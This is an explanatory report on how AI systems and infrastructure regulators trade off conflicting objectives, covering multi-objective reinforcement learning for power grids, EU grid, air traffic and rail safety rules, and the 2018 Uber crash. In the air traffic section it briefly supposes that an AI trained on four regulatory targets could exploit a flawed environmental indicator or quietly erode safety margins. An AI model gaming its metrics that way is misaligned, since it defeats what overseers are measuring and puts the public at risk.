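All three can hold only if the outcome is equally common in both groups or the predictions are perfect. In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova showed a similar conflict for yes-or-no predictions.

Suppose an electricity company uses AI to detect theft in two districts of 1,000 households each. In the north 200 households steal electricity, and in the south 100 do. The system catches 80% of thieves in both districts, and 80% of its accusations are correct in both. It therefore accuses 200 northern households, 40 of them wrongly, and 100 southern ones, 20 of them wrongly. But the north has 800 honest households and the south has 900, so an honest household is more than twice as likely to be accused in the north (5%) as in the south (2.2%).

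The company could equalise an honest household's risk of being accused at 5% in both districts by accusing 45 honest southern households instead of 20, but then only 64% of accusations in the south would be correct. As long as the system makes some false accusations and catches the same share of thieves in both districts, it can't equalise both that risk and the share of accusations that are correct.

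This matters for infrastructure when a company acts on a system's predictions about individual customers, for example to inspect for theft, disconnect people for unpaid bills or register those who need protection from power cuts. The company then has to decide which error is worse. For theft, it might equalise the rate of false accusations across groups. For a register of people on home ventilators, missing someone is far more serious than including someone unnecessarily, so it should probably equalise the share of patients missed in each group and keep that share very low.

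The theorem doesn't apply to allocating delays, track or curtailment, because these tasks don't require predicting a yes-or-no outcome for each person. It also matters little in practice when the outcome is almost equally common in each group. But the company has to know the true rate in each group. If inspectors have mostly visited the north, the records will show more theft there even if theft is equally common in both districts, and a system trained on those records will keep sending inspectors to the north.

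## How can an AI system be trained without merging its objectives?

Reinforcement learning usually gives an agent one reward after each action. A simulator can just as easily return a list, with separate numbers for line loading, emissions and the curtailment that falls on the worst-off district. The agent then learns to predict a separate long-run total for each:

V(s) = (V₁(s), V₂(s), …, V_d(s))

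Here Vᵢ(s) is the expected total of reward i from state s onwards, and d is the number of objectives. The agent can take only one action at a time, so someone must eventually decide how the d values determine that action. Engineers can postpone this decision by training many policies, or make it in advance by setting limits or an order of priority.

### Training many policies and choosing afterwards

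Developers can postpone choosing how to weight the objectives by training a policy for each of many sets of weights and letting people compare the results. Training each policy takes a lot of computation, so it matters which weights they try next. An algorithm called deep optimistic linear support picks the weights at which a new policy could improve most on the existing ones.

Suppose the objectives are spare line capacity and infrequent switching, each scored from 0 to 10. The algorithm starts by training on each objective alone. The capacity policy scores (10, 2) and the switching policy scores (3, 9). If w is the weight on capacity, their totals are

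capacity policy: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

switching policy: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

Both totals are 6 at w = 0.5. If training has found the best possible score on each objective, no policy can exceed 10 on capacity or 9 on switching, so a new policy could total at most 9.5 at this weight, and the algorithm trains there next. If the new policy scores (8, 6), its total is 7, and its line crosses the other two at w = 0.67 and w = 0.375. Given the results so far, any further gain is at most 0.67 at w = 0.67 and 0.75 at w = 0.375, so the algorithm tries w = 0.375 next. It continues until no crossing point could yield enough improvement or the computing budget runs out.

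An operator chooses among the policies after training, when they can see what each one achieves. If every training run finds the best policy for its weights and the search finishes, the resulting set of policies contains a best one for every weighted sum. In practice, training often falls short of the best policy, which also makes the algorithm's estimates of the remaining gain unreliable. Even when training succeeds, the set can miss compromises that are not the best under any weights, because each run uses a weighted sum.

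Another option is to train one policy that takes the weights as an input, alongside the state of the grid. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) describes this as more scalable than retraining for each new preference. An operator could then shift weight towards safety during a storm without waiting for a new policy. *Geometric Pareto Control* (2026) notes that priorities in physical systems may well change during operation, as the system nears a limit. But the one policy has to work well across all trade-offs, including ones that were rare in its training.

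### Setting a limit and letting the price adjust

If people know what limit they want, the agent can maximise one objective and treat the others as constraints. *RL2Grid* sets this out for power grids. The agent maximises

L = J − Σ λᵢ × (Cᵢ − τᵢ)

J is the expected total reward, Cᵢ is the expected total of an unwanted quantity such as hours of overload, and τᵢ is its limit. The multiplier λᵢ works as a price on breaking the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price, which rises while the cost exceeds the limit and can fall once the policy is safely below it. After each round of training, the basic rule is

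λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − τ))

where η controls how fast the price moves.

Suppose an operator allows two hours of overload a week and training can find only two policies. A bold policy saves €20,000 a week with five hours of overload, and a cautious one saves €8,000 with one hour. The bold policy scores better as long as the penalty λ is below €3,000 per hour of overload. λ starts at zero, and after each round it rises by €400 for each hour above the limit or falls by €400 for each hour below it. After three rounds with the bold policy, λ reaches €3,600 and training switches to the cautious one. Two rounds later, λ has fallen to €2,800 and training switches back, so it keeps alternating between the two policies.

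From then on, one round in four uses the bold policy, and overload averages exactly two hours a week. But a developer who stops training in one of those rounds gets a policy with five hours. A third, compromise policy might save €10,000 with two hours of overload. It would meet the limit and save more than the cautious policy, yet at every value of λ, either the cautious or the bold policy would score better. For any fixed λ, the formula is a weighted sum, so it can miss a good compromise in the same way.

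Researchers have worked on the oscillation for years. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a widely recognised problem and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, so that the agent is penalised for a breach before λ has adjusted. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but tests it only in simulation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual update of λ with one designed to stop it from jumping between extremes, and meets the limits on average cost in all six test settings.

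With this approach, people state their preferences before training, as a limit on the hours of overload they will accept. They don't have to put a price on an hour of overload, which most people would find much harder. Training produces that price (about €3,000 an hour in the example), and a regulator who finds it absurdly high or low can change the limit.

If training converges, the constrained quantity is guaranteed to stay within its limit on average, but not during training or in any particular week. *RL2Grid* notes that limits on a running total are often easier to train with, but limits that apply at every moment better describe a grid's safety requirements. One response is to learn a separate multiplier for each state of the system. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, the extra network this requires makes the oscillation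 worse, so the paper adds its faster penalty.

### Ranking the objectives

A lexicographic agent needs an order of priority instead of a limit. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent estimate a long-run value Qᵢ(s, a) for each objective i and each action a. In every state, it keeps the actions that come within a tolerance t of the best on the top objective:

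keep a if Q₁(s, a) ≥ max Q₁(s, ·) − t

Among the actions it has kept, it applies the same test to the next objective, and so on down the list.

In the overloaded line example, with no tolerance, the rule picks the nearby gas plant (85% loading) over curtailment (88%, at half the cost). With a tolerance of four points, it treats the two as equally safe and picks curtailment because it is cheaper. The tolerance stops the agent from paying without limit for a tiny safety gain, but it can also cause rank reversal. If another remedy becomes available that reaches 82% for €500,000, curtailment is no longer within four points of the best option, and the rule picks the gas plant instead.

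Skalse and colleagues proved that their method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under certain conditions. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. It is generally impossible to know that gap in advance. A tolerance that small also makes the rule almost strictly lexicographic, so the proof does not apply at the larger tolerance that makes the rule sensible for a grid.

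The guarantee is weaker for larger tolerances. With a tolerance of t, the long-run loss on the top objective is at most t ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. With γ = 0.99 and t = 0.1, the loss can reach 10, because the agent may give up a little safety at every step.

Unlike setting a fixed limit, ranking the objectives doesn't require anyone to know beforehand how safe the system can be. A limit of two hours of overload may be impossible to meet in a stormy week, but the agent can still follow a ranking. People set their preferences before training by ordering the objectives and choosing the tolerance. Skalse and colleagues don't promise safety while the agent is learning, so anyone using the method on infrastructure would have to train the agent in a simulator.

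A threshold rule counts every result beyond a fixed level as good enough. If any loading below 90% counts as safe, curtailment and the gas plant both pass, and curtailment wins because it is cheaper. Adding an expensive third remedy doesn't change that choice. Training a system to follow such a rule is difficult, however. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the few earlier methods had no theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed even to reach the goal.

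Standard training requires the agent to split the total score into present and future parts, which it can't do with a threshold, as with other nonlinear scores. If a threshold allows two hours of overload a week, whether another hour on Friday is acceptable can depend on what happened on Monday. Tercan and Prabhu propose repairs and a new algorithm, which they tried on standard benchmark problems.

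### An experiment on a five-node grid

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, by Thomas Lautenbacher of the German grid operator 50Hertz and colleagues at TenneT and Delft University of Technology, describes the first attempt to train a set of policies for switching substations. The agent receives three rewards at each step:

- *Line loading*: the sum of (limit − flow)² over all lines, with zero for an overloaded line.
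- *Deviation from the normal layout*: a positive reward if every substation is in its default state, a small penalty if a few are not, and a larger one if many are not.
- *Switching frequency*: a baseline reward if the agent has not switched anything in the current period, such as an hour or a day, and penalties that increase with the number of switches.

The printed loading formula gives the most extra reward for relieving lines that are already lightly loaded, which is the opposite of how the 2019 competition's score works. This is probably a mistake, since Lautenbacher and colleagues call the formula the competition's standard reward.

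The agent predicts the long-run total of each reward separately. After an action, it calculates for each reward how much better things turned out than predicted. This difference is called the advantage. The algorithm then combines the three:

A = w₁ × A_loading + w₂ × A_deviation + w₃ × A_switching

Optimistic linear support chooses the objective weights for each training run, up to a fixed number of runs. A new policy can start from the network trained with the nearest objective weights, which saves time.

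Compared with choosing weights at random, this search gave a set of policies that was twice as dense and much closer to the best front found, though that front came from the two methods' own results. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible results a set of policies dominates. It averaged 44.6 and 37.4 for the two methods, with standard deviations of 27 and 32, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

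In their abstract, Lautenbacher and colleagues report how long the grid survived under policies trained on all three rewards, compared with a policy trained on line loading alone. Each test week had 2,016 steps, and the table gives the average percentage of the week completed before the grid failed. The last column is recalculated from the other two.

| Test | Three rewards | Line loading only | Difference (points) |
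| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No line failures | 94.83 | 82.66 | 12.17 |
| Up to two failures a day | 97.68 | 58.61 | 39.07 |
| Up to four failures a day | 90.33 | 66.47 | 23.86 |
| No failures, 75% of the training | 90.44 | 84.95 | 5.49 |
| No failures, half the training | 95.27 | 73.39 | 21.88 |

The paper reports a gain of 10.17 for the test without failures, but the two figures used to calculate it differ by 12.17. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion unless one of those figures is also wrong.

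A bigger concern is that the results look noisy. The loading-only policy survived longer with up to four failures a day than with up to two. The three-reward policies did better with two failures a day than with none, and better with half the training than with all of it. There were only 20 weekly scenarios, with 16 for training, two for validation and two for testing. Repeating the training from up to 20 random starting points averages out luck in training, but can't show whether the two test weeks are typical.

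The selection rule may also favour the three-reward policies. For each starting point, Lautenbacher and colleagues trained a set of them and kept the one that survived longest. They don't state whether they measured survival on the validation weeks or the test weeks. If they used the test weeks, selection alone could produce a large gap. Suppose every policy, however it was trained, has an even chance of surviving the whole week and otherwise fails halfway through. A single policy then lasts 75% of the week on average, while the best of five lasts 98%, because the chance that all five fail is only 1 in 32.

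Selecting on the validation weeks would remove this bias, but the three-reward side would still have had several attempts. A fairer comparison would train the loading-only policy just as many times and select the best run by the same rule. The published selection rule instead excludes policies trained on a single reward, because the study is about policies trained on several.

The gap, if it is real, is evidence that including more objectives improves survival, but not that keeping them separate does. Each three-reward policy learned from one fixed weighted sum, so an engineer who put the same rewards and weights into an ordinary single reward would probably get a similar policy. Separating the objectives did help with the search for good weights.

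Lautenbacher and colleagues think agents that learn to switch less and stay near the normal layout develop more robust strategies. This is plausible, since operators also prefer that layout. But training was very short, with only 2,048 samples and four update cycles even at the full budget. A half-trained agent that mostly leaves the grid alone might survive longer simply because it makes fewer bad moves, and its advantage could shrink with more training.

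The final selection is also based only on survival. A policy that switches constantly would be chosen over one that rarely switches if it lasted one step longer, even though the front is meant to show operators this kind of difference. Lautenbacher and colleagues justify this by saying that an operator's ultimate goal is to keep the system secure for as long as possible. They acknowledge that a five-node grid doesn't reflect the complexity of a real one, and that their work doesn't yet include cost or environmental effects.

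### Plans for the Dutch grid

TenneT's GridOptions tool, which gives operators several schedules for the next day, uses limits, priorities and weights at different stages. Viebahn and colleagues first exclude layouts that overload a line or have more than three open connections inside substations. A lexicographic filter then ranks the remaining layouts by how many consecutive hours they stay safe, and breaks ties by loading or by the number of open connections.

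For each set of random weights, the tool then finds the path through the day with the lowest total penalty, much as a route planner does. Every change of layout adds a penalty. Finally, the tool groups similar schedules and picks a few from each group, including the best on each objective. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compare this with "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against several options so that they are less likely to follow a single recommendation blindly or ignore it.

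In the tool's first deployment, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of schedules, because calculating new ones every day took too long and operators have to understand an unfamiliar schedule thoroughly before using it on a live grid. TenneT recalculated the shortlist's effects for each day's forecast and planned to revise the list about once a month, after discussing new schedules with the operators. Even so, Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple schedules often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. The deployment suggests that operators' attention limits the number of useful options at least as much as computing power does.

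Some of the same TenneT researchers worked on making the search faster. In *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025) argue that existing multi-objective reinforcement learning can't scale to a real grid. Their grid model has 1,659 substations, 1,338 lines and about 100,000 permitted layouts.

One approach is to merge the objectives for training and separate them again for planning. One of its two agents learns from a single reward that gives a weight of 0.15 to low loading now, 0.7 to the number of hours the layout stays safe, and 0.15 to low loading during those hours. After training, the agent recommends a layout for each hour of the next day. For each possible number of layout changes, a planning program then searches for the switching times that give the lowest peak loading. Removing the dominated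 plans leaves an approximate Pareto front.

This takes four to seven minutes for each day planned. El Manyari and colleagues count a day as solved if at least one plan avoids overloads after any single failure. The method solved all 31 unseen days from the same period as the training data, and more than 75% of 181 later days, which was better than the operators' fixed strategies. The lower success rate on later days shows that the quality of a front depends on the agent used to produce it. All the plans use layouts recommended by an agent with one set of weights, so the planner can't offer a compromise that depends on a layout the agent never suggests.

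Some planning problems may not require training. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, calculated the complete Pareto front for a heavily congested day on part of the Dutch grid, within fixed limits on switching and complexity. Their objectives were peak loading after any single failure, the number of open connections, the number of layout changes and the hours spent outside the normal layout.

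The last three are whole numbers, so the algorithm can go through their combinations and find the lowest loading for each. It needs no weights and doesn't miss compromises where the front curves inward. Once the power flows for every layout were available, it found 83 distinct trade-offs in under three minutes. More than 163 million schedules achieved one of these trade-offs.

The exact front also served as a check on an approximate method. The best version of an evolutionary search, which improves schedules by combining and mutating them, found nine of the 83 trade-offs. It missed every schedule without overloads, while the exact method found several, including one that changes the layout only once. An operator who saw only the incomplete front from the evolutionary search might have concluded that switching couldn't solve the problem and paid power plants instead.

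This result comes from one day, with perfect forecasts and a simplified power-flow model that doesn't check voltages. The algorithm also can't yet handle one of GridOptions' objectives, the amount of switching between successive layouts, because the amount of switching depends on pairs of layouts. The three minutes don't include calculating the power flows in advance, which takes substantial time.

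Tools of this kind remain rare in daily operation. Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, reviewed software for reconfiguring grids and found it still confined to tests or limited control-room support. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based partly on observations at TenneT, describes advice as flowing only from tool to operator. A tool that learned from operators' choices could narrow its list to the schedules they are likely to consider.

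### Learning preferences from comparisons

All these methods need someone to write down the rewards. People often find it easier to compare two examples, such as two simulated weeks on a grid, and say which is safer or which they would prefer overall. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to learn both the rewards and the weights.

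Their method keeps two kinds of disagreement apart. It assumes that people broadly agree on what each value means, so it learns one shared reward for safety, one for comfort, and so on. It then sorts people into groups that put similar weights on these values, and learns a set of weights for each group. If two runs have total rewards A and B, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

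P = e^A ÷ (e^A + e^B)

A lead of one point gives a predicted probability of 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The method adjusts the rewards and weights until these predictions match the answers as closely as possible. At the same time, it trains a policy that takes a group's weights as input, and collects new comparisons of the policy's behavior.

The new comparisons were essential. In one test, simulated firefighters had to balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. An earlier method, which learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, predicted 91.5% of held-out preferences correctly, but the policies trained on its rewards were useless. The new method predicted 96.8% and produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true rewards. A reward model can therefore be right about most of the examples people have judged and still train an agent badly,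 because the agent seeks high scores in situations outside those examples.

The other test used a simulated car that had to balance reaching its destination, staying safe and keeping the ride comfortable. The new method predicted 90.8% of preferences, against 89.0% for the best existing method, and used fewer groups. It was clearly better at learning what safety and comfort meant.

The tests used only simulated people, 15 in the firefighter task and 28 in the car task, whose preferences all followed a weighted sum, as the method assumes. The tests therefore can't show how the method would handle someone who won't give up any safety for any amount of comfort. The assumption that people agree on what each value means may hold reasonably well for line overloads, but it looks doubtful for fairness.

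CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on an EU research project covering power grids, railways and air traffic, lists a preference-based agent and an interactive search for dividing airspace into sectors among the results up to September 2025. An airspace supervisor can steer such a search towards a preferred layout. Shared infrastructure is harder, because the groups affected by a decision can't each have their own policy. If the method finds that one group of customers cares most about low bills and another about avoiding blackouts, the operator still has to run one grid for both.

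## How do infrastructure regulators already handle conflicting aims?

When customers want different things from the same grid, someone with authority has to choose for all of them. Regulators in electricity, aviation and rail were making such choices long before AI, though not all in the same way. Even within electricity, European rules set a limit for some risks and a price for others.

### The N-1 criterion as a legal limit

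The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires each grid operator in the EU to keep a list of possible failures and simulate them at least every 15 minutes. The regulation's N-1 criterion requires the equipment that remains after any listed failure to stay within its security limits. When the simulation reveals a problem, the operator must use "the most effective and economically efficient" remedy. Cost therefore helps decide between remedies, but in principle it can't justify leaving the grid insecure.

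An operator doesn't have to meet the criterion while it is switching equipment or preparing a remedy. It can also count remedies that it could apply after a failure when it assesses whether the grid is secure. In the example of the overloaded line, doing nothing meant a loading of 112% after the worst failure. Doing nothing could still be lawful if the line can safely carry that much for 15 minutes and the operator can reconfigure the substation in five.

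The largest exception is for local problems, meaning those that can't spread beyond the operator's own control area, which for RTE is all of mainland France. Unless a member state decides otherwise, an operator need not meet the criterion if a failure would have only local consequences, and it may leave a local problem alone if relieving it would cost money. The European limit mainly protects neighbouring grids from each other. If an engineer programs an AI system to treat N-1 as absolute on every line, the operator may therefore pay for remedies that the law doesn't require.

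The limit also depends on which failures are on the list. The loss of a single line or power plant is an ordinary failure. Several failures with a common cause, such as the loss of two lines on the same pylons in a storm, must go on the list if the weather makes them much more likely or if their impact would be high. Someone still has to judge what counts as "much more likely" or "high".

A limit of this kind implies a price for preventing an overload, but that price varies enormously with the probability of the failure that would cause it. Suppose a remedy costs €40,000. If the failure it guards against has a 1 in 100 chance of happening that day, the operator is paying €4 million for each overload it prevents. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is paying €400 million. An economist would rightly call this inconsistent. The limit is still defensible on practical grounds, because operators often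 don't know the probability of a rare failure, and they can check a yes-or-no limit in the minutes they have.

Emissions are not among the regulation's criteria for choosing a remedy. The EU's 2019 Electricity Regulation partly fills this gap. It lets operators order renewable plants to reduce output only if there is no alternative, or if the alternatives would be disproportionately expensive or seriously endanger the grid.

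### A price for unserved electricity

A grid can be secure against every listed failure and still have too few power plants for a cold, windless evening. Having enough capacity to meet demand is called *adequacy*, and EU law weighs this kind of reliability against its cost. The *value of lost load* is the harm to customers, in euros, of going without one megawatt-hour of electricity they wanted. The *cost of new entry* is what a new power plant, or a customer paid to reduce demand, would need to earn to be worth adding.

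Elia (2024), the Belgian grid operator, explains how these two figures produce a *reliability standard*, the number of hours of shortage a year that a country should accept. Separating the cost of new entry into fixed and running costs gives

hours of shortage a year = fixed cost ÷ (value of lost load − running cost)

Suppose one megawatt of new capacity has a fixed cost of €60,000 a year and costs €200 an hour to run, and the value of lost load is €20,000 per megawatt-hour. The standard is then 60,000 ÷ 19,800, or about three hours a year. If there were five hours of shortage a year, the extra megawatt would prevent €99,000 of harm after running costs, so it would be worth building. If there were two, it would prevent only €39,600, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. On this reasoning, it would be a mistake to aim for no shortages.

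This is the strongest example in infrastructure regulation for using a single score. The method puts supply and cost in one unit, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the result is only as accurate as the value of lost load, which is very hard to measure. According to *Security of EU electricity supply* (2024), a report by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, the choice of assessment method alone can change this value fivefold. If it were €4,000 instead of €20,000 in the example, the standard would rise from three hours to almost 16.

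Countries have also applied the common method differently. *Overview of the implementation landscape* (Reichl, Rusch and colleagues, 2024), a review of national practice for ACER, lists departures from the method. ACER has since attributed part of the considerable variation between national values to inconsistent use of the method, so differences in what customers want don't explain all of it. In 2026 ACER published the first EU-wide dataset on the cost of new entry. ACER (2026) reports that companies and regulators who commented on a draft broadly agreed about gas plants but differed more on batteries and on payments to customers for using less electricity.

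A government uses the price once, to set the standard that planners then treat as a target, and the price plays no part in control-room decisions. The Danish Energy Agency's *Fastsættelse af pålidelighedsstandard i Danmark* explains that Denmark's energy regulator proposes the standard, and the state or an authority it appoints decides. The agency puts the highest price in the day-ahead electricity market at about 30 kroner per kilowatt-hour, or roughly €4,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a plant that ran only during three hours of shortage would earn about €12,000 per megawatt, far less than the €60,000 it needs in the example. This shortfall is one argument for paying plants to be available.

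EU countries spent €11 billion in 2024 on measures to secure electricity supply, according to ACER's *€11 billion spent EU-wide on fragmented electricity security-of-supply support in 2024* (2025). Power cuts across the EU averaged under two hours that year, and none of them came from inadequate supply. The outage figures alone can't show whether the spending prevented shortages or countries bought more capacity than they needed.

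Because the standard counts only hours, an hour in which 1% of demand goes unmet counts as much as one in which 10% does. An average value of lost load also doesn't show who loses power. If analysts base it on what people would pay to avoid a cut, poor households may count for less, as low-income passengers would in a market for landing slots.

Grid regulators put a price on the risk of a supply shortage but set a limit on the risk of a spreading blackout, because a price per megawatt-hour suits shortages much better. In a shortage, operators can usually disconnect districts in turn for an hour or two, so the harm grows roughly in line with the energy that customers don't get. When one overloaded line brings down the next, nobody knows how far the damage will spread.

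### Four separate targets for air traffic

European air traffic regulation uses neither a single price nor one overriding limit. Under the Single European Sky, the EU's programme for coordinating national airspace, the Commission sets targets for several years at a time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1688* (2024) covers 2025 to 2029 and has a separate article for each of four areas:

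| Area | Main indicator |
| --- | --- |
| Safety | How well developed each provider's safety management is, on a graded scale |
| Environment | How much further flights travel than the most direct route |
| Capacity | Average minutes of delay per flight from limits on traffic en route |
| Cost-efficiency | Yearly change in the cost of handling a standard unit of traffic |

No formula adds these targets together, so a provider can't use low costs to make up for long delays. The targets still conflict. Suppose a provider handles two million flights a year and could cut the average delay from 0.5 to 0.4 minutes by spending €10 million on more controllers. That would save 200,000 minutes of delay at €50 a minute. If a minute of delay costs airlines more than €50, the controllers are worth hiring, but hiring them makes the cost target harder to meet.

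The scheme partly resolves this conflict by letting a country exceed the cost trend if the European Commission judges that the extra spending is necessary to meet its capacity target. Providers also face bonuses and penalties for delay, which put some monetary value on it. Each country must propose local targets consistent with the EU-wide ones, and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1040* (2025) deals with draft targets for 2025 to 2029 that failed this test. Governments and the Commission negotiate the trade-off between cost and delay, and they never have to state it as a number.

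Reducing delay and protecting the environment also conflict. In the summer of 2019, the European network manager, Eurocontrol, and national providers sent some flights around congested airspace in central and western Europe and kept others at lower altitudes. This reduced delay, but the affected flights burned more fuel. The environmental indicator would show only part of the damage because it measures horizontal distance, so an aircraft that flies the direct route at an inefficient altitude gets a perfect result. An AI system trained to meet the four targets could learn to exploit this.

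The safety indicator measures how a provider manages safety rather than how often aircraft come too close. This makes sense when accidents are too rare to measure, but a provider could meet the target while an automated tool slowly reduced the margins between aircraft.

### Accepting a risk on the railways and at work

Railway regulators spend less effort on comparing objectives and more on deciding when a risk is low enough. Under the EU's common safety method, a company that makes a significant change to the railway must show that each serious hazard is acceptable, in one of three ways:

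- The company follows an established *code of practice* that covers the hazard.
- It compares the change with a similar *reference system* that is already in use and has an acceptable safety record.
- It makes an *explicit estimate* of how often the hazard will occur and how bad the results will be, and compares this with a criterion.

An independent body then checks the work. For the explicit estimate, EU rules set fixed limits on how often technical failures may happen. A failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths may happen no more than once in a billion operating hours. The limit is once in ten million hours for a failure that would typically kill very few people.

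The first two ways let a company rely on trade-offs that others have already made, often over decades and after accidents. A new AI system may have no code of practice and no similar predecessor, so the company has to make the explicit estimate. Testing alone can't provide that estimate. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a company would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand trains running day and night about 340 years. It is much easier to let the AI propose train movements and have a conventional interlocking block the dangerous ones, because the safety case then depends mostly on the interlocking.

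Britain has a more openly economic rule. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts interpret this phrase through *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a fall of rock. An employer must take a safety measure unless its cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the reduction in risk. In numbers, this means

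take the measure if cost ≤ factor × benefit

where the factor is greater than one. Suppose a railway values preventing a death at £2 million, and a new barrier would prevent an expected 0.5 deaths over its lifetime. The benefit is £1 million. If the barrier costs £2.5 million, ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects it. With a factor of three, the railway must build it.

The law doesn't specify the factor. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive mentions figures from about two to ten, with higher factors for higher risks. With a factor of two, the railway could refuse to build the same barrier, so the decision can depend on a number that is open to argument. But an employer that is prosecuted must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

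The European Commission thought this rule gave employers too much room and took Britain to the EU's Court of Justice, which rejected the complaint in 2007. The two sides disagreed about whether cost should be a defence at all, which is close to the dispute between constraints and weighted sums. The British rule allows savings to compensate for risk, but at a rate that deliberately favours safety.

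### What outsiders can see

| Approach | How it settles a conflict | Who sets the exchange rate | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-1 criterion | A limit, with cost deciding among acceptable remedies | EU rules and national exceptions, with operators judging some failures | Annual figures on disconnections and time spent in insecure states |
| Reliability standard | A price, which governments turn into a number of hours | Governments, using an EU method | The price, the formula and the result |
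| Single European Sky | Separate targets, with some exceptions | Governments and the Commission, mostly by negotiation | Results for each area, but no overall price |
| EU rail safety method | Accepted practice, comparison or estimated risk | Authors of codes and thresholds, with independent assessors checking their use | The grounds for accepting each hazard, mainly for assessors |
| Gross disproportion | A price tilted towards safety | Employers first, then regulators and courts | The employer's reasoning, if someone challenges it |

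The explicit price is the easiest to criticise because it is visible. ACER's reviewers could find countries using the common method inconsistently because those countries had to calculate a number. To criticise the price of delay in air traffic in the same way, reviewers would first have to work it out from budgets and results. Keeping objectives separate shows when one of them gets worse, but it can hide how much the decision-maker was willing to pay to prevent that.

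Grid operators must publish separate figures every year for energy not supplied, time in alert and emergency states, and reserve shortages. An operator that uses a remedy outside the standard categories must justify it to its regulator and publish the justification. The annual reports would be a natural place to record the effects of an AI system, since they already separate the results that a competition score adds together.

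### The 2018 Uber crash

Uber's engineers made comparable trade-offs for a self-driving test car, but no regulator reviewed them. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

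The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore did not predict that she was crossing until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour.

The software then waited for one second. Uber had programmed this pause, called *action suppression*, for emergencies that needed harsh braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the crash entirely. Hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the car sounded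 an alert, began to slow down gently, and hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when it recognised the emergency. A rough calculation suggests that without the pause, but within both limits, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour. If the braking could also have built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 miles per hour.

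A constraint protects whichever objective it applies to, so using constraints doesn't automatically protect safety. Uber's software set a fixed limit on harsh braking and pursued safety only within that limit, rather than combining smoothness and safety in a badly weighted score. This let the severity of a crash vary, whereas European grid rules put the limit on security and let cost vary.

Uber had a safety reason for caution, since a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe, and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, with improved software, so this doesn't show that the pause was unnecessary at 45 miles per hour.

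Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking. Uber's system switched this off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance, but an independent track test also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed down significantly.

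The design relied on the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But Uber had made that failure more likely. It had cut the crew from two people to one in late 2017, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year. It had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for the risks of testing.

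Uber's testing had almost no outside oversight. Arizona didn't require Uber to apply for permission to test or to submit a safety plan. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had no standard for automated driving or automatic emergency braking. It invited developers to assess their own safety, but it neither required these assessments nor approved them. Uber submitted its first assessment almost eight months after the crash.

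The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require these assessments and evaluate them. It also recommended that Arizona have experts review a developer's plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators before issuing a permit. A careful reviewer might have asked about the one-second pause, but neither recommendation specifically requires a developer to disclose how many false alarms it is trying to avoid, or how much extra risk it accepts to do so.

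## How can evaluators judge a system on many indicators at once?

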